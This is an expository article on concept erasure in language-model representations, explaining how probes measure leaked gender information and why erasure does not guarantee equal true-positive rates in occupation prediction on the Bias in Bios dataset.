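# Probe Leakage and Downstream Fairness After Concept Erasure

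## Probes, concept erasure and the occupation-prediction task

Concept erasure techniques edit a machine-learning model's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen attribute of a person, most often gender or race. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trace the idea to research on fair classification, where the worry is that a model that has picked up someone's gender will use it. To check that an erasure has worked, researchers train another classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the edited vectors. If the probe does no better than a blind guess, they treat the attribute as removed. This result does not by itself show that a system built on the edited vectors will treat men and women alike. Much of the evidence on that question comes from a single task, predicting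 people's occupations from their online biographies.

### From a text to a prediction

A classifier takes numbers as input, so the text must first be converted into numbers. The crudest way is a bag of words, a long vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the text contains that word and 0 if it does not. Many erasure experiments still use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits the text into word pieces, gives each piece a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on the others. Researchers then usually take the output vector for a marker placed before the first word as a summary of the whole text. This vector is the representation, *h*, and it has 768 entries in the standard small version of BERT.

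A task head then takes *h* and returns a prediction Ŷ. For occupations, the head is usually linear. It computes a score *w_y* · *h* + *b_y* for each occupation *y*, where the weights *w_y* and the constant *b_y* are specific to that occupation, and predicts the occupation with the highest score. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) points out that a deep network divides in the same way. Its last layer is the head, and everything before that is an encoder that produces *h*.

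Erasure applies a transformation to the encoder's output, *h*, and the head receives only the edited version. Akbari and colleagues call this post-hoc erasure because it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The alternative is to retrain the encoder, which takes more compute and requires access to the model.

### The Bias in Bios data

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built the dataset in *Bias in Bios* (2019) to find out how automated recruiting tools might treat men and women differently. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with two capitalised words (probably a name) followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018, and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. The occupations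 are very uneven in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers.

The researchers took the task label Y from the opening sentence of each biography, then removed that sentence. For a biography that began by calling its subject a registered nurse, the classifier receives only a few sentences about a degree and years of work in weight-loss surgery and patient education. The researchers took the gender labels from pronouns. People tend to write such biographies themselves, in the third person, so De-Arteaga and colleagues regarded these labels as probably self-identified, while noting that a binary label leaves out anyone who does not fit it. They also noted that people with biographies on the web are not a representative sample of the workforce.

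With the bag-of-words representation, their classifier correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. The difference between two such rates is the true-positive-rate gap, or TPR gap. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a pool even more male than the profession. Across the 28 occupations, the gap was strongly correlated with the existing share of women (0.85).

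De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns, and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", then retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but they remained very large for some occupations, and their correlation with the share of women fell only to 0.74. The remaining text still revealed gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, where chance accuracy is 50%, one classifier predicted gender from the cleaned bag of words with 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. The words most predictive of gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word that correlates with gender was not feasible.

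In a less noticed result from the same paper, however, the neural network gave weight to the word "women" even when predicting occupations with little or no TPR gap. A classifier can evidently use gender information without recognising one group less often than the other, so the presence of gender information and the inequality of outcomes were already separate in the first study of this dataset.

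The task is still used. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) has sixteen open language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, pick an occupation for each of 30,000 of the biographies from a prompt that lists the 28 options, with no task-specific training. Women make up 46.1% of that sample, so a gender probe that labeled every subject a man would be right about 54% of the time. That is the chance level for a gender probe on Bias in Bios, unless the researchers have balanced the groups first.

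### What a probe measures

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A researcher runs texts through a trained model without changing it, collects the representations, and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property from them. The researcher then records how well the probe does. In the erasure literature, the property is the protected attribute Z. The score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on *h*, so a weak probe can miss what a stronger one would find.

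Researchers commonly read a low probe score to mean that the property is absent from the representations, or at least not present in a usable form. Belinkov sees the disconnect between the probe and the original model as the main limitation of probing. The two are trained separately and for different targets, so the probe's score is evidence about the information in *h* but does not show whether the original model's predictions depend on that information. The same disconnect applies to erasure. A gender probe trained on all the biographies together is trained without occupation labels, while the TPR gap compares true positive rates between men and women who share an occupation.

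### Iterative nullspace projection and linear guardedness

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced by Ravfogel and colleagues, uses a probe to erase a concept. It first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from *h*. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of representations. The further a vector lies along it, the more probable the classifier rates one gender, such as female. INLP then subtracts from every *h* its component along that direction. This leaves the vectors in the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where its weighted sum is zero, so the classifier gives every biography the same score.

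One round is rarely enough, because many directions carry some information about gender. INLP therefore trains a new linear classifier on the flattened vectors, flattens the direction that classifier uses to predict gender, and repeats until no new linear classifier beats the majority guess. These steps combine into a single matrix P, and the erased representation is P*h*. With a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension. For the BERT representations of Bias in Bios, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers.

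They refined the method for occupation prediction because gender can remain predictable among the nurses alone even when the biographies as a whole contain no linear gender information. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, to remove the information from each occupation separately.

INLP protects only against the kind of probe it trains. Ravfogel and colleagues sorted word vectors by their association with men or women. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting this association had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% on the same vectors.

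Nor are many rounds needed. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, obtained comparable protection against linear probes with one projection, which removes the direction running from the average vector of one group to the average vector of the other. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. Their target is linear guardedness: a representation linearly guards Z if no linear predictor reading *h* achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (Convex losses include the ones that logistic regression and least squares minimise.) They showed that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation:

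E[*h* | Z = *z*] = E[*h*] for every group *z*.

If the loss is convex, equal group means imply guardedness. A linear predictor's average loss on each group is at least its loss at the group's mean. When the means are equal, the predictor's output is the same at each of them, so a constant predictor with that output does at least as well. LEACE is a formula that equalises the means in one step while moving the vectors as little as possible.

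Under this definition, *h* can linearly guard gender even when a simple threshold on *h* predicts gender accurately. Suppose *h* is a single number. Nine men in ten have the value 1 and the tenth has −9, while nine women in ten have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both groups average zero, so *h* linearly guards gender, and logistic regression trained on equal numbers of men and women would make the same prediction for everyone. Yet the rule "positive means man" is right nine times in ten. Ravfogel and colleagues had originally defined guarding as the absence of any classifier in the chosen class that is more accurate than the majority guess, and this *h* does not meet that definition.

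### A recruiter looking for surgeons

Suppose a recruiter searches biographies to find surgeons for a group of hospitals. The hospitals don't want gender to play any part, so an engineer erases it from the representations of the biographies. A probe trained to predict gender from the erased representations is then 54% accurate, no better than guessing that everyone is a man. The recruiter trains a new occupation classifier on the same representations and tests it on 100 male and 100 female surgeons. It correctly identifies 70 of the men and 60 of the women.

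The recruiter could see this problem even if the probe works correctly, because the probe guessed gender across all occupations at once and the complaint is only about surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisations or describe themselves differently. For example, if female surgeons write more about patient education, the classifier may be more likely to label them as physicians, whether or not their gender can be predicted from the vectors.

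The numbers in the story are invented, but Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured something similar in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Before erasure, a neural-network probe identified gender in Bias in Bios with 99.4% accuracy. After one of their stronger erasures, it scored 54.1%, where a blind guess scores 53.5%. New occupation classifiers trained on the erased vectors still had a root-mean-square TPR gap of 0.082 across the 28 occupations, down from 0.156. That is a real improvement, but occupation accuracy also fell from about 80% to 54%, and a classifier that makes so many errors for both sexes may have less room to favour one of them.

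Newer methods lose less accuracy. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) kept occupation accuracy at about 74%, with gender-probe accuracy around 56%, but they still write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". In the paper that introduced INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues argued that a head given only guarded vectors cannot take gender into account, "ensuring fair classification". They also cautioned, in their discussion of limitations, that the method may correlate with fairness measures but is not designed to ensure them.

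### Who trains the head

What erasure does for the surgeons also depends on what happens to the task head afterwards, and there are three situations to keep apart.

A company that already uses a classifier may insert the erasure step before the classifier's head and leave the head's weights unchanged, which is called using a frozen head. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) note in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that this is the normal case for language models, because retraining the last layer is usually too expensive or there is not enough data. The head keeps the weights it learned from the original vectors, so erasure stops any influence that gender had through the erased directions.

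The company may instead fit a new head on the erased vectors, as the recruiter did. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend this because erasure can reduce the old head's accuracy. But a retrained head can use any remaining information that helps predict occupations, and some of that may differ between men and women. Belrose and colleagues compared the TPR gap on LEACE-erased vectors before and after refitting the occupation classifier, and found that refitting undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

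In the remaining situation, whoever does the erasing publishes the representations and never learns what others build on them. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) divides the work among a data producer who cleans the data, a data user who makes the decisions, and a data regulator who receives guarantees about fairness, so the producer need not know the task or trust the user. *FARE* (2022) provides a certificate, a number that bounds how far any classifier trained on the published vectors can depart from demographic parity, which requires predictions to be distributed alike in both groups whatever the true labels. The certificate applies to one population, and demographic parity is a different quantity from the TPR gap.

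*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier across all possible populations. It also proves a limit on equalised odds, which compares the groups among people with the same true label and so includes the surgeons' problem. Given two genuinely different tasks, no representation can allow accurate classifiers for both and also guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds on both. A producer who wants the published biographies to be useful for finding surgeons and for some other, unrelated search therefore cannot promise equal recognition rates in both.

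## How attribute leakage and true-positive-rate gaps are measured

Researchers measure leakage by comparing a probe's predictions of Z from *h* with the best guess possible without *h*. They measure unequal treatment by comparing the task head's predictions for men with its predictions for women. There are several ways to turn either comparison into a number, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

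### Accuracy, AUROC and compression

Researchers most often measure leakage by comparing a probe's accuracy on held-out examples with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. On Bias in Bios, always guessing the largest gender group is about 54% accurate, so a gender probe with 56% accuracy is only about 2 points above this baseline. On a balanced dataset, it would be 6 points above.

A probe's accuracy doesn't reflect information too weak to change the best guess. For example, a sample might contain biographies of 900 men and 100 women, with a certain phrase appearing in 100 of the men's and 60 of the women's. The phrase raises the probability that the subject is a woman from 10% to 37.5%, but "man" is the better guess with or without it. A probe that uses only this phrase therefore can't exceed the majority baseline of 90%.

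AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does reflect the phrase. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for "woman" than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.74. A probe with no information gets 0.5 however unequal the groups are in size, which makes AUROC the more convenient score when one group is small. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gives every woman a 51% probability of being a woman and every man 49% gets a perfect 1, the same as a probe that gives them 99% and 1%.

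Compression takes the probabilities into account, along with how much data the probe needs. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, use it as their main measure of gender information, following a method that Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 called minimum-description-length probing. The idea is to count the bits needed to send someone the gender labels when both parties already have the representations. The sender transmits a first block of labels at one bit each. Both parties then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next block, where a label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on to the end. For *n* binary labels with a first block of size *n*₁,

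compression = *n* / (*n*₁ − Σ log₂ *p_i*),

where the sum runs over the labels after the first block and *p_i* is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label. Two representations can support equally accurate probes in the end and still differ in compression, because one probe learned the attribute from a few hundred examples and the other needed many thousands.

The natural baseline for compression is 1, meaning that *h* saved no bits, but this can mislead because uneven groups push the score above 1 on their own. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues. A probe that had learned only this percentage would need about 0.60 bits per surgeon, a compression of 1.67 without any help from *h*. Orgad and colleagues avoided this by probing on test data with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation.

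The other is that even an untrained network passes on much of its input. They probed RoBERTa, a model of the same design as BERT, after training it to predict occupations, and found a compression of 4.12, or about a quarter of a bit per label. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, probably because words like "she" leave a trace even in an untrained network's output. A compression of 4 is therefore no evidence that training taught the model about gender. The pretrained model reached 10.12 before occupation training.

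### When the adversary fails and a fresh probe succeeds

All three scores depend on which probe is used and how it is trained. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how much this matters. They trained a small recurrent network to encode tweets for a sentiment task, along with an adversary, a probe that learned to predict the tweet author's race from *h*. Each update improved the adversary and changed the encoder to make the adversary fail. The race labels were proxies inferred from the author's location and word choice. The two groups were equal in size, so chance accuracy was 50%.

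The adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there, standing at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets, which reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, fresh probes scored between 56.0% and 63.1% where the adversaries had scored about 50%. Adversarial training did reduce leakage, since a fresh probe reached 64.5% on race when the encoder had trained without an adversary. But the adversary's own score suggested complete erasure, so it was useless as a measure of how much information remained. A likely reason for the gap is that the encoder only ever had to defeat the adversary in its current state, while the fresh probe could keep training on vectors that no longer changed.

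The search for a simple remedy failed. A bigger adversary helped in some settings and hurt in others, as did giving the adversary more weight. Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but using ten made the main task impossible to train. The tweets for which fresh probes consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words than the others, so the adversary may have seen those words too seldom to remove them from the encoding.

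The experiment also bears on which data should count as held-out. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the fresh probe did even better, at 59.7%. Testing a probe on data it wasn't trained on helps avoid counting memorised labels as leakage. If the eraser wasn't fitted to those data either, the test can also reveal whether erasure works less well on new examples, which are the only kind a deployed system processes.

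A probe can also score well by detecting something correlated with the protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg built uneven datasets in which, for instance, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the fresh probe on balanced data, because otherwise it could have predicted gender by recognising sentiment. Similarly, a probe on Bias in Bios can beat a blind guess at gender by telling nurses from surgeons. Conditional leakage rules this out by comparing people with the same occupation.

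### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, put the problem in terms of mutual information, I(*h*; Z), which measures how much knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about Z and is zero only if the two are independent. For any probe that outputs a probability *r*(Z | *h*),

I(*h*; Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log *r*(Z | *h*)].

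H(Z) is the entropy of the attribute, the uncertainty about it before observing *h*. The second term is the negative of the probe's average log loss. The two sides are equal if the probe's probabilities match the true ones. Otherwise, the right side is smaller by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A good probe score on enough new data therefore demonstrates leakage, but a bad score doesn't show how much information the probe missed, which can be arbitrarily large for a restricted class of probes.

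Gupta and colleagues re-examined two adversarial methods whose developers had reported almost perfect removal of gender from UCI Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census and used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained a classifier with the adversary's architecture on the finished representations, and it could not predict gender at all. They then applied standard scaling, which subtracts the mean from each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation, and the same classifier could predict gender when trained again. They concluded that these methods may only "obfuscate" the attribute. Adding a normalisation layer to the adversary during training made little difference.

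Scaling is reversible and adds no information. It doesn't enlarge the set of functions that such a network can represent, because the first layer's weights could absorb it. Scaling changed whether training found a good solution. A leakage score therefore depends on the optimiser and the preprocessing as well as the class of probes. Many people routinely scale their inputs, so an ordinary user of these representations would have recovered gender without trying to. Some of the resulting income classifiers treated men and women less equally than a baseline trained with no concern for fairness.

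The score also depends on what the person running the probe knows. Simai and colleagues tested this on MiMiC, which shifts and stretches one group's vectors until their mean and covariance match the other group's. They used it to remove information about whether a prompt to a language model was toxic. Newly trained probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy in the original vectors and 71.3% in the altered ones. But the alteration can be reversed, and probes trained after reversing it reached 84.9%.

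### Current practice with several probes

Recent papers deal with this by running many probes and reporting the highest score. For each representation, Akbari and colleagues train a neural network three times and a support vector machine (SVM) under seven settings. The SVM uses a radial kernel, so it classifies a vector largely by its similarity to particular training examples. In one of their trials, the neural networks scored at chance while an SVM reached about 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks matched the SVM. As with the scaling result, the representation had contained the information, but the networks had failed to learn it.

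Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers as their main probe and checked their erased vectors with three other probes. One of these, *k*-nearest neighbours, classifies a vector by a vote among the closest training examples.

| Dataset and attribute | Majority share | Four-layer network | SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
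| Tweets (mention task), race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets (sentiment task), race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

No single probe is strongest on every task. On the mention task, which is predicting whether a tweet addresses another user, measured leakage is under 3 points with the network and above 7 with nearest neighbours. Reporting the maximum is the cautious choice, but other reporting choices can make a method look better. For their main curves, Simai and colleagues take the probe's highest accuracy over three restarts, but they also favour their method by training five versions of the eraser and reporting the one with the best trade-off between task accuracy and leakage.

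They also tested for dependence without a probe, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic whose true value is zero only if two variables are independent. They computed it between erased vectors and race labels, then compared the result with the values from 500 random shuffles of the labels. In samples of 1,000 tweets, the real value never stood out from the shuffled ones. In samples of 5,000, it stood out in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for the sentiment task, where chance alone would produce about one in 20. Some race information therefore survives erasure but is too faint to detect in the smaller samples, so a null result should always be reported with its sample size.

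Akbari and colleagues suggest also looking at the probe's training accuracy. A flexible network can usually memorise labels, even random ones, provided the points are far enough apart, so if it can't fit gender on its training data, the men's and women's vectors probably overlap. In their run on Bias in Bios, both training and test accuracy of a five-layer network fell to near chance as erasure went on. They caution that some classifier can nearly always memorise finitely many points in a high-dimensional space, so the check is meaningful only for a probe of reasonable flexibility. Low training accuracy can also mean that the probe failed to train, as their own networks did on vectors from which an SVM could predict gender. Training accuracy is therefore weak evidence alone, but useful alongside several kinds of probe.

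### The gap for one occupation

On the outcome side, the basic quantity is the true positive rate of the people of gender *z* in occupation *y*, meaning the share of them whom the classifier labels correctly:

TPR(*z*, *y*) = P(Ŷ = *y* | Z = *z*, Y = *y*).

The gap for that occupation is

Gap(*y*) = TPR(woman, *y*) − TPR(man, *y*).

For surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, the true-positive-rate gap (women minus men) is 0.545 − 0.71 = −0.165. Some papers subtract in the opposite order or report the absolute value.

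The same gap can have quite different consequences. If women make up a share π of an occupation, their share among the people whom the classifier correctly finds is

π TPR(woman, *y*) / [π TPR(woman, *y*) + (1 − π) TPR(man, *y*)].

The share of women among correctly identified candidates depends on the ratio of women's true-positive rate to men's, while the gap is the difference between the two rates. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a gap of −0.2 might come from rates of 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men, or from 0.7 and 0.9. If an occupation is 30% women, the first pair leaves a pool with 24.3% women and the second 25.0%. Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 also give a gap of −0.2, but leave only 12.5%. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated using each round's correctly identified candidates as the next round's pool, and the under-represented gender's share kept shrinking.

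A TPR gap does not measure which wrong occupations the classifier assigns to the people it misses. The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers only after the researchers swapped the gendered words in their biographies. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of these women as models. To capture such errors, Orgad and colleagues also compute separation, which compares the whole distribution of predictions for, say, female teachers with the distribution for all teachers.

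The TPR gap also does not isolate the effect of gender words. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured that effect by removing first names and swapping gendered words such as "she" and "he". These edits changed 5.5% of predictions for the bag of words, 4.6% for their recurrent network and 12.2% for averaged word vectors. A classifier whose predictions never changed could still have TPR gaps, because men and women in the same occupation write different biographies.

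### Combining 28 gaps into one number

Bias in Bios has 28 gaps, and papers usually report a summary of them. Consider a simpler invented case with three occupations:

| Occupation | Share of women | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 70% | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Surgeon | 15% | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Teacher | 50% | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

The plain average of the gaps is −0.017, close to zero, because women's advantage in two occupations offsets their disadvantage in the third. That is no comfort to a female surgeon. The root mean square avoids the cancellation by squaring first:

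Gap_RMS = √[(1/*K*) Σ Gap(*y*)²],

where *K* is the number of occupations. Here it is √[(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0025)/3] = 0.132. Squaring gives large gaps extra influence, so the surgeons account for about three-quarters of the total under the root. Every occupation has equal weight regardless of size, so in Bias in Bios the rappers count as much as the far more numerous professors.

Orgad and colleagues instead sum the absolute gaps, Σ |Gap(*y*)|, which gives 0.35 in the example. The sum doesn't give large gaps extra weight, but it grows with the number of classes, so a sum over 28 classes can't be meaningfully compared with a sum over two.

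Their other summary is the Pearson correlation between each occupation's gap and its percentage of women. In the example this is 0.98, and the classifier favours whichever gender is more common in each occupation. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the gaps. If all three gaps shrank to a tenth, the root mean square would fall to 0.013 but the correlation would still be 0.98. Large gaps can also have a correlation near zero if they are unrelated to the occupation's gender balance. A paper that reports only the correlation may therefore miss a real improvement or a real problem.

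### Demographic parity and worst-group accuracy

The demographic-parity difference ignores the true labels altogether. For a yes-or-no decision it is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = man)|.

Akbari and colleagues average the absolute difference between men's and women's prediction rates over all occupations, which can make a large disparity look small when there are many occupations. For a classifier on unerased BERT vectors of Bias in Bios, they report an average difference of 0.020 and a root-mean-square TPR gap of 0.157. Over the 28 occupations, the differences add up to 0.57. Giving men the same distribution of predicted occupations as women would require changing the predictions for about 29% of the men.

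A perfect classifier would not have a demographic-parity difference of zero, because men and women differ in how often they are surgeons or nurses. Gupta and colleagues, who use demographic parity throughout, repeat an older objection that an employer can satisfy it by choosing qualified candidates from one group and random ones from the other. They use it because they can prove that the mutual information I(*h*; Z) sets an upper limit on the demographic-parity difference of any decision based on *h* alone, so limiting the information also limits the difference. A probe cannot supply this guarantee, because the theorem needs an upper bound on the information and a probe gives a lower one. The theorem also does not cover TPR gaps.

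Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any combination of true label and protected attribute:

min over *y*, *z* of P(Ŷ = *y* | Y = *y*, Z = *z*).

With groups defined this way, this measure is the lowest TPR, which in the example is 0.55, for female surgeons. Because it is a level and not a difference like the other outcome measures, it can be low even when the classifier does equally badly on men and women. It also depends entirely on one group, often a small one, so it is the outcome measure most affected by chance.

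### Sampling error

A TPR is a proportion, and its precision depends on how many people of that gender and occupation are in the test data. The standard error of a gap is approximately

√[TPR_m(1 − TPR_m)/*n*_m + TPR_w(1 − TPR_w)/*n*_w],

where *n*_m and *n*_w are the numbers of men and women. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of 300 men and 70% of 50 women. The gap is 0.10 in size and its standard error is 0.07, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.23. The data are consistent with no gap, and with one twice as large as the estimate. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 50 women, and testing more men would barely help.

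Groups this small are a realistic concern even in a dataset of nearly 400,000 biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues put a quarter of each occupation into the test data, which leaves about 350 rappers, men and women combined. Seven of the 28 occupations had fewer than 1,000 training biographies for at least one gender, which implies fewer than about 385 in the test data. Probe accuracy is far more precise because it is computed on all 99,335 test biographies, so an accuracy near 54% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. Leakage and gaps measured on the same data can therefore differ greatly in reliability, and a weak relation between them may be partly due to noise in the gaps.

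Orgad and colleagues balanced the test data by discarding people from the larger group. This makes the TPRs noisier but does not bias them. With 50 men instead of 300, the standard error in the example rises from 0.07 to 0.09.

Noise also inflates these summaries. The square of a measured gap is on average the square of the true gap plus the square of the standard error, so averaging over occupations does not remove this inflation. If a classifier had no true gap in any of 28 occupations and each gap were measured with a standard error of 0.07, its root-mean-square gap would be around 0.07 and its absolute gaps would add up to about 1.6. If the three gaps in the invented table each had that standard error, a corrected root mean square would be √(0.0175 − 0.0049), or 0.11, rather than 0.132.

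Repeating the experiment with new random seeds, as most of these papers do, measures how much the result varies between training runs. If every run uses the same test biographies, it does not measure how much the result depends on which biographies are in the test set. Researchers can estimate this by resampling the biographies with replacement many times and recomputing the gaps each time. When comparing gaps before and after erasure, each resample should contain the same people in both conditions, because the classifier will make many of the same errors in both, and these cancel in the difference.

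### Gaps that shrink because the better-served group does worse

In the invented table, an engineer could close the surgeons' gap by raising the women's rate from 0.55 to 0.75, or by lowering the men's from 0.75 to 0.55. The root-mean-square gap falls from 0.132 to 0.065 either way, even though the classifier finds no additional female surgeons in the second case. Worst-group accuracy rises to 0.75 in the first case but stays at 0.55 in the second.

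In the extreme case, a classifier labels everyone a professor. It is right about every professor and wrong about everyone else, so every TPR gap and the demographic-parity difference are zero. But its accuracy is only about 30%, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Erasure can produce milder forms of this, because it often removes some information about occupations along with gender. If a classifier loses the same fraction of its correct predictions for men and women, every gap shrinks by that fraction, but the ratio between the rates stays the same. For example, cutting both surgeon rates by a third would reduce the gap from 0.165 to 0.11, and women would still be 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier found. The erasure by Saillenfest and Lemberger that cut the gap from 0.156 to 0.082 also lowered occupation accuracy by about a third. If all the rates had fallen in that proportion, the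 gap would have been about 0.105, so a general loss of accuracy could explain roughly two-thirds of the improvement. This estimate is rough because accuracy gives more weight to large occupations. Settling the question would require separate true positive rates for men and women in each occupation, before and after erasure.

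## Why removing an attribute does not equalise true positive rates

The usual case for erasure as a fairness method is an argument with three premises:

1. A task head receives only *h*, so it can treat men and women differently only through information about gender in *h*.
2. A probe's accuracy measures that information.
3. The less of this information there is, the smaller the TPR gap will be.

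Probe accuracy is an unreliable measure of erasure, because one probe can miss what another would find. Even better probes would not show whether true positive rates are equal. If an eraser makes *h* statistically independent of gender, no probe can beat a blind guess, but a head that uses *h* may still correctly classify a far larger share of female surgeons than of male ones.

### What independence guarantees

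Take any head, and let *A_y* be the set of representations that it labels as occupation *y*. If *h* is independent of Z, then

P(Ŷ = *y* | Z = *z*) = P(*h* ∈ *A_y* | Z = *z*) = P(*h* ∈ *A_y*).

The last expression is the same for men and women, so the head labels the same share of each group as surgeons, as nurses, and so on, which is demographic parity. The proof holds for any head, linear or nonlinear, even one built by someone who wants to discriminate.

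A weaker version holds when a little information remains. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the best possible gender classifier is right with probability ½ + ε. If a head labels a share *a* of the men and *b* of the women as surgeons, then guessing "man" for each predicted surgeon and "woman" for everyone else is right with probability ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, so *a* − *b* can't exceed 2ε. If the best possible accuracy is 55%, the two shares differ by at most 10 percentage points. To this extent, the premise about the head's input is correct.

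The true positive rate is a different probability, P(*h* ∈ *A_y* | Z = *z*, Y = *y*). It depends on the true occupation, which the head never receives and which *h* may not fully determine. In effect, the TPR gap for surgeons is a demographic-parity difference computed among surgeons only, and independence in a whole population does not carry over to every part of it. The link between the two is

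P(*h* ∈ *A* | Z = *z*) = Σ_y P(Y = *y* | Z = *z*) P(*h* ∈ *A* | Y = *y*, Z = *z*).

Perfect erasure makes the left side equal for men and women. The right side is a weighted average over occupations, so the averages for men and women can be equal even when the terms for individual occupations differ.

True positive rates can differ after erasure even if men and women have the same occupations in the same proportions. Suppose half of each group are surgeons and half are nurses, and *h* is a single digit, 1 for "surgeon" and 0 for "nurse". The digit is correct for 90% of the women and 70% of the men in each occupation, perhaps because the men's biographies are less informative. Half of each group has a 1, so *h* contains no information about gender. But a head that predicts occupation from this digit has a true positive rate for surgeons of 90% among women and 70% among men.

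*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which *h* is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses, and 0 for male surgeons and female nurses. If the four groups are the same size, *h* is independent of gender and also of occupation, but *h* and occupation together determine gender.

*Impossibility results for fair representations* shows the general problem with a simple construction. If a head gives at least two different answers, we can form a new population from people in one group who get one answer and people in the other group who get another. The head completely violates demographic parity in that population, however it behaved in the original one. The surgeons are a less contrived selection, but an eraser fitted to everyone still offers no guarantee for them.

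### Nurses and surgeons

The conflict is greater when men and women tend to have different occupations. For example, a dataset might contain 900 female nurses, 100 female surgeons, 100 male nurses and 900 male surgeons. A classifier that labels everyone correctly has no TPR gap. Yet anyone who sees only its predictions can guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon and be right 90% of the time. Any representation that makes this classifier possible must leak at least that much, because a probe could predict the occupation and then make the same guess.

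If *h* is independent of gender, any head must label the same share of men and women as surgeons, say half of each. Only 100 of the women are surgeons, so the most accurate way to label 500 women as surgeons is to include all 100 and add 400 nurses. Among the men, all 500 can come from the 900 real surgeons. This head correctly labels every female surgeon but only 56% of the male ones, and every male nurse but only 56% of the female ones. Its accuracy is 60%, the highest possible for a head that labels half of each group as surgeons.

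An eraser could also stop partway. The rows below start from perfect predictions and move equal numbers of female nurses and male surgeons to the wrong label:

| People moved, per gender | Women labelled surgeons | Men labelled surgeons | Gender guessed from predictions | TPR, female surgeons | TPR, male surgeons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
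| 200 | 300 | 700 | 70% | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| 400 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 56% | 60% |

The gap grows as leakage falls, whereas the argument for erasure implies that it should shrink. Labelling a different share of each group as surgeons doesn't help. If the head labels only 10% of each group as surgeons, it can classify every woman and every male nurse correctly, but it finds only 100 of the 900 male surgeons. For any share between 10% and 90%, the most accurate head's absolute gaps for the two occupations add up to 0.89, so changing the share only moves the inequality from one occupation to the other.

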